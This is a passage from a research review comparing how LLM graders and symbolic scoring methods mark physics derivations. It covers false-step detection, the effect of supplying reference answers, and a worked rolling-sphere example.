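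The human markers also ranked the essays very differently, with an average correlation of just 0.05, so there was almost no shared ranking to match. The result is more a reason for caution about MAD as a measure than evidence about marking physics derivations. Tang and colleagues' exam study is closer to that task. In it, a single full-mark example made GPT-4o much too strict on middling answers.

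One study tested the grading of plots, using 1,400 from 100 student and AI submissions to a laboratory computing course. The researchers gave three models that could read images the preceding notebook and a general scale from 0 to 5, but no mark scheme. The models' Spearman correlations with the human marks ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Some of that agreement may come from the easy distinction between the student submissions, which averaged 64 marks out of 70, and the AI submissions, which averaged 41. Still, a model can evidently grade well without a reference when the faults are visible, such as a missing label or a badly chosen axis.

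### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The false-solution test changed the reference but did not ask whether a grader could find a faulty step. The Durham group took up that question in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the study of LLM solutions whose definition of the first false step appeared earlier. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection designed to be hard for LLMs. Nobody planted errors in the 237 solutions. They fell into three groups:

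- 130 had a correct answer and no false step.
- 83 had a wrong answer.
- 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step.

Eight other LLM runs would be needed to call this a grading experiment, so Yeadon and colleagues set a simpler task.

 

Each checker checked solutions first without the correct answer and later with it. The prompt described the answer as known to be correct, but included a warning that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions that the checker flagged and the share of sound solutions that it passed. Guessing scores 0.5.

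Giving the grader the correct answer raised average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Giving it an answer that the prompt called unverified produced about half that gain. The table shows where the improvement came from, and its first two rows are calculated from the published averages.

| Solutions | Number | Checker's correct decision | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
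| Wrong answer | 83 | Flag | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, false step | 24 | Flag | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no false step | 130 | Pass | 66% | 76% |

Yeadon and colleagues estimate that giving the grader the correct answer raised recall (the share of faulty solutions flagged) by 0.299 for solutions with wrong answers. For solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning, recall changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030), so the correct answer gave no detectable help, though the data don't establish that it did harm.

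A program that flagged every wrong final answer without reading the working would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on the same solutions, better than the checkers' average. It would catch 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all 130 sound ones, but miss the 24 that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Giving the checkers the correct answer barely changed their balanced accuracy on solutions with right answers, which rose from 0.586 to 0.597. It mostly made them more likely to pass any solution that agreed with it.

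The 24 errors were mostly minor. Eight occurred in explorations or were corrected later, seven concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the result. Only two undermined the argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin lowers a certain resonance frequency. The solution's argument was instead that the amplitude falls, though the frequency does too.

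An examiner might not deduct marks for many of the other 22, so missing them would often have little effect on the final mark. Missing them matters more when the grading is meant to tell a student or researcher which steps are false.

### Swapping the answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so the researchers also kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer in the prompt. They ran this test on seven checkers, leaving out Kimi K3 because its provider fixes its randomness setting at a high value.

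In the first test, the prompt presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. Across 82 faulty solutions, the share flagged was 0.659 lower than with the true answer (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711) and 0.389 lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a checker working without an answer had identified the exact step that was wrong. It passed the solution in 98 of these cases when given the matching false answer, but in only two when given the true answer.

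The second test used 50 sound solutions and presented another model's wrong answer as correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 0.580 (0.451 to 0.699). In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the checker marked a step inside the derivation as wrong, rather than the conclusion. A student who received such feedback would look for a mistake in correct work.

False answers misled even the best checkers. Claude Fable 5, for example, flagged 83% of the faulty solutions when given no answer, but only 19% when given a false answer that matched the solution. Yeadon and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to trust an answer described as known to be correct. However, a checker that does so may score highly because the answer is reliable rather than because it can follow the argument.

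Reference answers can also be false by accident. Of 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. They used corrected answers in the experiment, but a grader using a benchmark that hasn't had such a review could reward a solution for repeating a mistake in the reference answer.

### Finding the false step

The checkers were much worse at locating errors than at detecting that a solution contained one. They flagged a faulty solution and correctly identified its first false step 26.1% of the time without the answer and 37.9% of the time with it.

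Much of this gain came from flagging more solutions. When the checkers flagged a faulty solution, they named the right step in about 42% of cases without the answer and 45% with it. The share of all faulty solutions flagged at too late a step rose from 21% without the answer to 35% with it. This would fit a checker working backwards from a wrong conclusion, but the experiment can't confirm that.

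Some of the apparent failures reflect uncertain labels, since annotators in the Durham pilot named the same step less than half the time. The errors were probably clearest in the 19 solutions where the physicists, the LLM debate and the final label all agreed on the step. In those solutions, the checkers found the step 38.2% of the time without the answer and 63.2% with it.

The labels are least reliable for the study's most interesting cases, the 24 right answers with wrong reasoning. The lead author adjudicated the labels for 16 of them. Language models helped to build the reference standard, and the process used the correct answers, which could have made subtle errors behind right answers easier to overlook. The first swap test is more reliable because it depends mainly on whether the final answer was wrong, and the physicists and the LLM debate agreed about final answers 95.6% of the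 time.

### Validating rubric scores on wrong answers

These results matter for any rubric score that researchers have validated mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Suppose a grader detects 95% of faulty solutions with wrong answers and 44% of those with right ones, as the checkers did on average. If a share w of the faulty solutions have wrong answers, its overall detection rate is:

0.95w + 0.44(1 − w)

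The grader detects 92% of the faulty solutions in the validation set if 95% of them have wrong answers, but only 70% if half have wrong answers and half have correct ones. As LLMs get better at reaching correct answers, a larger share of faulty solutions could have correct answers, so a grader validated on an older model's solutions may do worse on a newer one's.

This calculation can't be applied directly to marks. The checkers received a final answer, whereas a full mark scheme also describes the steps, which might help a grader find an error in a solution that reaches the right answer. But GPT-5.5 had detailed schemes for the Indian exams and still sometimes overvalued final answers that looked right.

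Researchers could measure the problem by reporting MAD and bias separately for solutions with right and wrong final answers. Yeadon and colleagues recommend also testing checkers with no answer and with a false one. If the verdict on an unchanged derivation changes, the original score depended partly on the answer supplied.

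## The same solutions scored by each method

The differences between the methods are easiest to see on a single problem, invented here for illustration. A solid sphere of mass m and radius R starts from rest and rolls down a slope without slipping. The question asks for its speed v after it has dropped through a height h. The five solutions were written to expose disagreements between the methods, so average scores across them would not be meaningful.

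The reference solution has five lines, each worth one mark:

1. mgh = ½mv² + ½Iω², the energy balance, where ω is the rate of rotation and I is the moment of inertia (a measure of how hard the sphere is to spin)
2. I = 2mR²/5
3. v = ωR, the condition for rolling without slipping
4. gh = 7v²/10
5. v = √(10gh/7)

### What a physicist might award

The question includes an instruction to show working, so a right answer doesn't automatically earn full marks. The grader gives credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, unless that mistake removes a large part of the problem.

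| Solution | What the solver writes | Human mark |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Inverted fraction | Lines 1 to 4, then v = √(7gh/10) | 4 |
| (b) Wrong constant | Line 1, I = mR²/2, line 3, gh = 3v²/4, v = √(4gh/3) | 4 |
| (c) No rotation | mgh = ½mv², v = √(2gh) | 0 |
| (d) Cancelling errors | mgh = ½mv² + Iω², I = mR²/5, then lines 3 to 5 | 3 |
| (e) Forces and torque | mg sin θ − f = ma, fR = Iα, line 2, a = αR, a = (5/7)g sin θ, v² = 2ah/sin θ, line 5 | 5 |

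In (e), θ is the angle of the slope, f is friction, a is the sphere's acceleration and α is its angular acceleration.

The solver in (b) used the moment of inertia of a solid cylinder and made no other mistake, so she loses one mark. The solver in (c) also made one mistake, but that mistake left him almost nothing to work out. A scheme with a separate mark for using conservation of energy would give him one mark.

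The mark for (d) is the most debatable. The solver doubled the rotational energy in one line and halved the moment of inertia in the next, so the two changes cancel. Under Cambridge International's usual rule, the right answer would earn all five marks if the question had not asked for working. Some graders might suspect that the solver deliberately moved the factor of ½ into I, and so deduct at most one mark.

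### Formula matching and ancestor closure

In the dependency graph for this problem, arrows run from lines 1, 2 and 3 to line 4, and from line 4 to line 5. Strict matching counts only the reference lines that appear in the solution, while ancestor closure also counts every line that leads to a matched one. The next subsection shows how the EED scores in the last column are calculated.

| Solution | Human mark | Formulas matched | Ancestor closure | EED |
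|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Inverted fraction | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50.9 |
| (b) Wrong constant | 80% | 40% | 40% | 41.8 |
| (c) No rotation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.8 |
| (d) Cancelling errors | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100 |
| (e) Forces and torque | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100 |

Both formula methods give the solution with the wrong constant half the mark it deserves. The solver made one mistake, but it changed three of her five formulas. Ancestor closure can't restore the lost marks because it needs a later line to match, and none does.

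Ancestor closure gives the forces-and-torque solution the 100% it deserves, because the final answer matches and every other reference line leads to it. The solution with cancelling errors also gets 100%, for the same reason. Both receive the mark for the energy balance, although the forces-and-torque solver didn't need it and the other solver got it wrong.

Counting matches differently would not solve this. Suppose the forces-and-torque solver puts 2mR²/5 straight into the torque equation instead of writing it on its own line. Then only her final answer matches the reference, while the solution with cancelling errors matches the final answer and two other lines. Any rule under which extra matches never lower the score must therefore give the solution with cancelling errors at least as many marks as the valid one. A physicist gives it fewer, because two of its unmatched lines are false, while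 the valid solution's unmatched force equations are true. A program that only looks for reference formulas cannot distinguish a false line from a true one that is missing from the reference.

Recalculation would correct some of these scores. If a program put I = mR²/2 into the reference solution and recalculated lines 4 and 5, it would get gh = 3v²/4 and v = √(4gh/3), and the solution with the wrong constant would earn its four marks. The program would first have to recognise that the solver meant this line as the moment of inertia. Combined with strict matching, recalculation would leave the solution with cancelling errors at three marks and would still undermark the forces-and-torque solution.

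The score for the inverted-fraction solution depends on how the matcher handles negative solutions. As with v² = 2gh and v = √(2gh), Zhao and colleagues' published procedure would treat lines 4 and 5 as different whenever it solved for v. With three variables and ten trials, that would happen in about 98% of runs. If the software discards negative solutions, a solver who writes line 4 correctly also gets credit for line 5. The inverted-fraction solution would then score 100% despite containing a wrong answer.

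The mass causes a similar problem. A solver might leave the m uncancelled and write mgh = 7mv²/10. Solving this equation for m gives zero, while line 4 doesn't contain m, so the published procedure would reject the match in more than nine runs out of ten. If the solver with the inverted fraction had written line 4 this way, her score would have fallen from 80% to 60%, although no physicist would care about the uncancelled m.

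Closure is also lenient toward alternative routes only when the answer is right. If the forces-and-torque solver inverted the fraction in her last line, she would match only line 2 and score 20%, though a physicist would probably still give her four marks.

### Edit distance on two versions of the tree

As written, the final answer √(10gh/7) has six nodes, with the square root drawn as a power of ½:

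```
^
├── ×
│   ├── 10/7
│   ├── g
│   └── h
└── 1/2
```

The three wrong answers differ from the correct one only in the fraction, which is 7/10, 4/3 or 2. That is one edit out of six nodes, so all three score 60 − 100/6 = 43.3.

The scoring program of Qiu and colleagues would probably use a different tree. It tells SymPy that every symbol is positive, and SymPy then splits the root of a product into separate roots. It also rewrites √(10/7) as √70/7. The reference becomes (1/7)√70√g√h, which has 11 nodes:

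```
×
├── 1/7
├── ^
│   ├── 70
│   └── 1/2
├── ^
│   ├── g
│   └── 1/2
└── ^
    ├── h
    └── 1/2
```

| Answer | SymPy's form | Edits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(7gh/10) | (1/10)√70√g√h | 1/7 becomes 1/10 | 50.9 |
| √(4gh/3) | (2/3)√3√g√h | 1/7 becomes 2/3, 70 becomes 3 | 41.8 |
| √(2gh) | √2√g√h | 1/7 disappears, 70 becomes 2 | 41.8 |

On either tree, the solver who left out rotation gets the same score as the one who included it but misremembered a constant, although the human marks were 0 and 4 respectively. The solution with the inverted fraction scores slightly better on SymPy's tree only because √(10/7) and √(7/10) both contain √70 once their denominators are rationalized.

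The results would change again if the question asked for a number. With h = 1 m and g = 9.8 m/s², the correct speed is 3.74 m/s, and the wrong constant gives 3.61 m/s, which is 3.4% too low. EED gives zero to a wrong number, but Xu and colleagues instructed their LLM judges to accept numerical answers within 5%, so a judge that followed those instructions would mark 3.61 m/s as correct.

### What LLM graders tend to do with such solutions

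There are no LLM marks for these five solutions, but measurements on other solutions suggest how they might go.

Without a mark scheme, an LLM might give too many marks to the solution that omits rotation, as several older models did with work that deserved almost none. The solution with the wrong constant tests whether a grader gives credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier error, which LLMs do inconsistently.

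The cancelling errors are harder to catch. Among solutions with a false step but the right final answer, the same checkers flagged 52% when they didn't have the answer and 44% when they did. They passed 76% of sound solutions when they had the answer. That is the closest available figure for the forces-and-torque solution, though it doesn't separate alternative routes from standard ones.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about which mistakes LLMs notice. They gave models a partial solution with an error planted in it and asked them to finish the problem:

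| Partial solution | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98% | 93% |
| Wrong dimensions | 93% | 64% | 0% |
| Wrong sign | 95% | 39% | 97% |
| Missing height h | 78% | 37% | 0% |

The figures are the percentages of correct final answers. DeepSeek-R1 had the most trouble with the wrong sign and the missing height, while DeepSeek-V3 recovered easily from the wrong sign but never from the other two errors. So the errors that are easiest to notice may differ from one LLM to another. Finishing someone else's solution also differs from marking it, since the model isn't prompted to look for mistakes.

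### Which mistakes models make most often

How much these scoring differences matter depends on how common each mistake is. PhysReason (Zhang et al.) identifies four main bottlenecks for LLMs: applying theorems, understanding the physical process, calculating, and analysing the conditions of the problem. The inverted fraction is clearly a calculation error. The solution without rotation could reasonably go under any of the other three headings, because the solver used an incomplete energy equation, treated rolling as sliding and ignored the no-slip condition.

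Xu and colleagues give frequencies. They took 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to Olympiad-level problems and sorted them into six failure modes. The last column shows what each might look like in the sphere problem:

| Failure mode | Share | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the setup or conditions | 31% | Treating the sphere as sliding |
| Choosing or applying the wrong law | 25% | Writing rotational energy as Iω² |
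| Algebraic or symbolic error | 18% | Inverting the fraction |
| Incomplete derivation | 13% | Stopping at gh = 7v²/10 |
| Misreading geometry or a diagram | 8% | Using the length of the slope as h |
| Numerical mistake | 6% | Entering a height in centimetres as metres |

The shares add up to 101%, which rounding can't explain with exactly 100 answers, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong, but a one-answer error doesn't change the broad pattern. Misread setups, wrong laws and misread geometry make up about two thirds of the failures, so mistakes like the missing rotation seem more common than algebra slips.

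The boundaries between the categories are less certain. The published example of an algebraic error is a solution that used an orbit radius of 18.0 m instead of 18.0 cm, but under the researchers' definitions, a unit-conversion error is a numerical mistake. The solution contains a second error, because the wrong radius would give a work function (the energy needed to free an electron from the material) of about −6,400 eV, not the reported 1.3 eV. A grader who did not deduct again for the first error's effects on later steps would still have to deduct something for the last step.

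Another experiment in the same paper suggests that calculation may matter more than these shares imply. When Xu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python on 400 problems, its answer accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. In the main test, it got about 72% of answers wrong. If algebraic and numerical errors caused 24% of those failures, they lowered its accuracy by about 17 points, so Python would have had to fix nearly all of them to produce the 15-point gain. Numerical and equation answers were more common among the 400 problems than in the full benchmark, which may explain part of the gain. Writing code could also have led the model to set out the problem more carefully.

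Mistakes confined to the last line, like the inverted fraction, seem to be rare. Xu and colleagues report that the rate of failures with every earlier step correct was highest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 7.8%. These failures typically involved errors in substituting numbers, handling signs or simplifying the final expression. Formula matching agrees with the human mark on the inverted fraction, but such mistakes make up only a small share of real failures.

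Zhao and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern on PhD qualifying problems, where the most common first errors were invalid conditions or assumptions, faulty derivation or computation, and misunderstanding of the process. An LLM assigned these labels after being told that the program's scored expressions already showed where each solution was right or wrong. If a solver started the sphere problem with forces and torque and then made a mistake, several correct equations would be missing from the list of matches, and the LLM might look for an error in valid work.

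These classifications all start from failed solutions, so they can't show how often a right answer comes from false steps. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, about 16% of the solutions with right answers contained a false step, usually a minor one. Pairs of errors that cancel as neatly as those in the sphere example are probably much rarer.

### Error types and scoring methods

The table below extends the comparison to nine types of error or difficulty. "Measured" means a study tested closely related cases, "implied" means the result follows from how the method works, and "unknown" means neither applies. Studies of LLM graders usually report results by exam, subject or type of question rather than by type of mistake, so most of the last column is unknown.

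Only three of the 36 cells contain measurements. The figure for units comes from Zheng and colleagues, and the figure for diagrams comes from GPT-5.5's two rounds of marking the Indian exams. The figure for cancelling errors comes from Yeadon and colleagues, and covers all solutions that reach the right answer with at least one false step.

| Error or difficulty | Formula matching | Ancestor closure | Edit distance | LLM grader |
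|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra slip | Implied: loses the line and later lines that use it | Implied: the same, unless a later line matches | Implied: below 60 if the answer is wrong | Unknown |
| Wrong constant | Implied: loses the line and later lines that use it | Implied: the same, unless a later line matches | Implied: below 60, often for a single edit | Unknown |
| Wrong law | Implied: loses the line and later lines that use it | Implied: the same, unless a later line matches | Implied: can score as high as a small slip | Unknown |
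| Cancelling errors | Implied: loses only the false lines | Implied: full marks | Implied: full marks | Measured: flagged in 52% of cases without the answer, 44% with it |
| Missing justification | Implied: loses unwritten formulas, ignores missing prose | Implied: no loss if the answer matches | Implied: no loss if the answer is right | Unknown |
| Invalid approximation | Implied: loses the line, as it may for a valid approximation | Implied: the same, unless a later line matches | Implied: depends on how many symbols change | Unknown |
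| Units | Measured: 38.6% of difficult unit and simplification cases judged correctly | Implied: repeats the matcher's mistakes | Implied: no check that the units make sense | Unknown |
| Diagram errors | Implied: missed unless they change a formula | Implied: missed unless they change a formula | Implied: missed unless they change the answer | Measured: average gap of 10.6% of the marks in round 1, 7.7% in round 2 |
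| Alternative routes | Implied: loses every reference line not used | Implied: full marks if the answer matches, little credit otherwise | Implied: full marks if the answer is right | Unknown |
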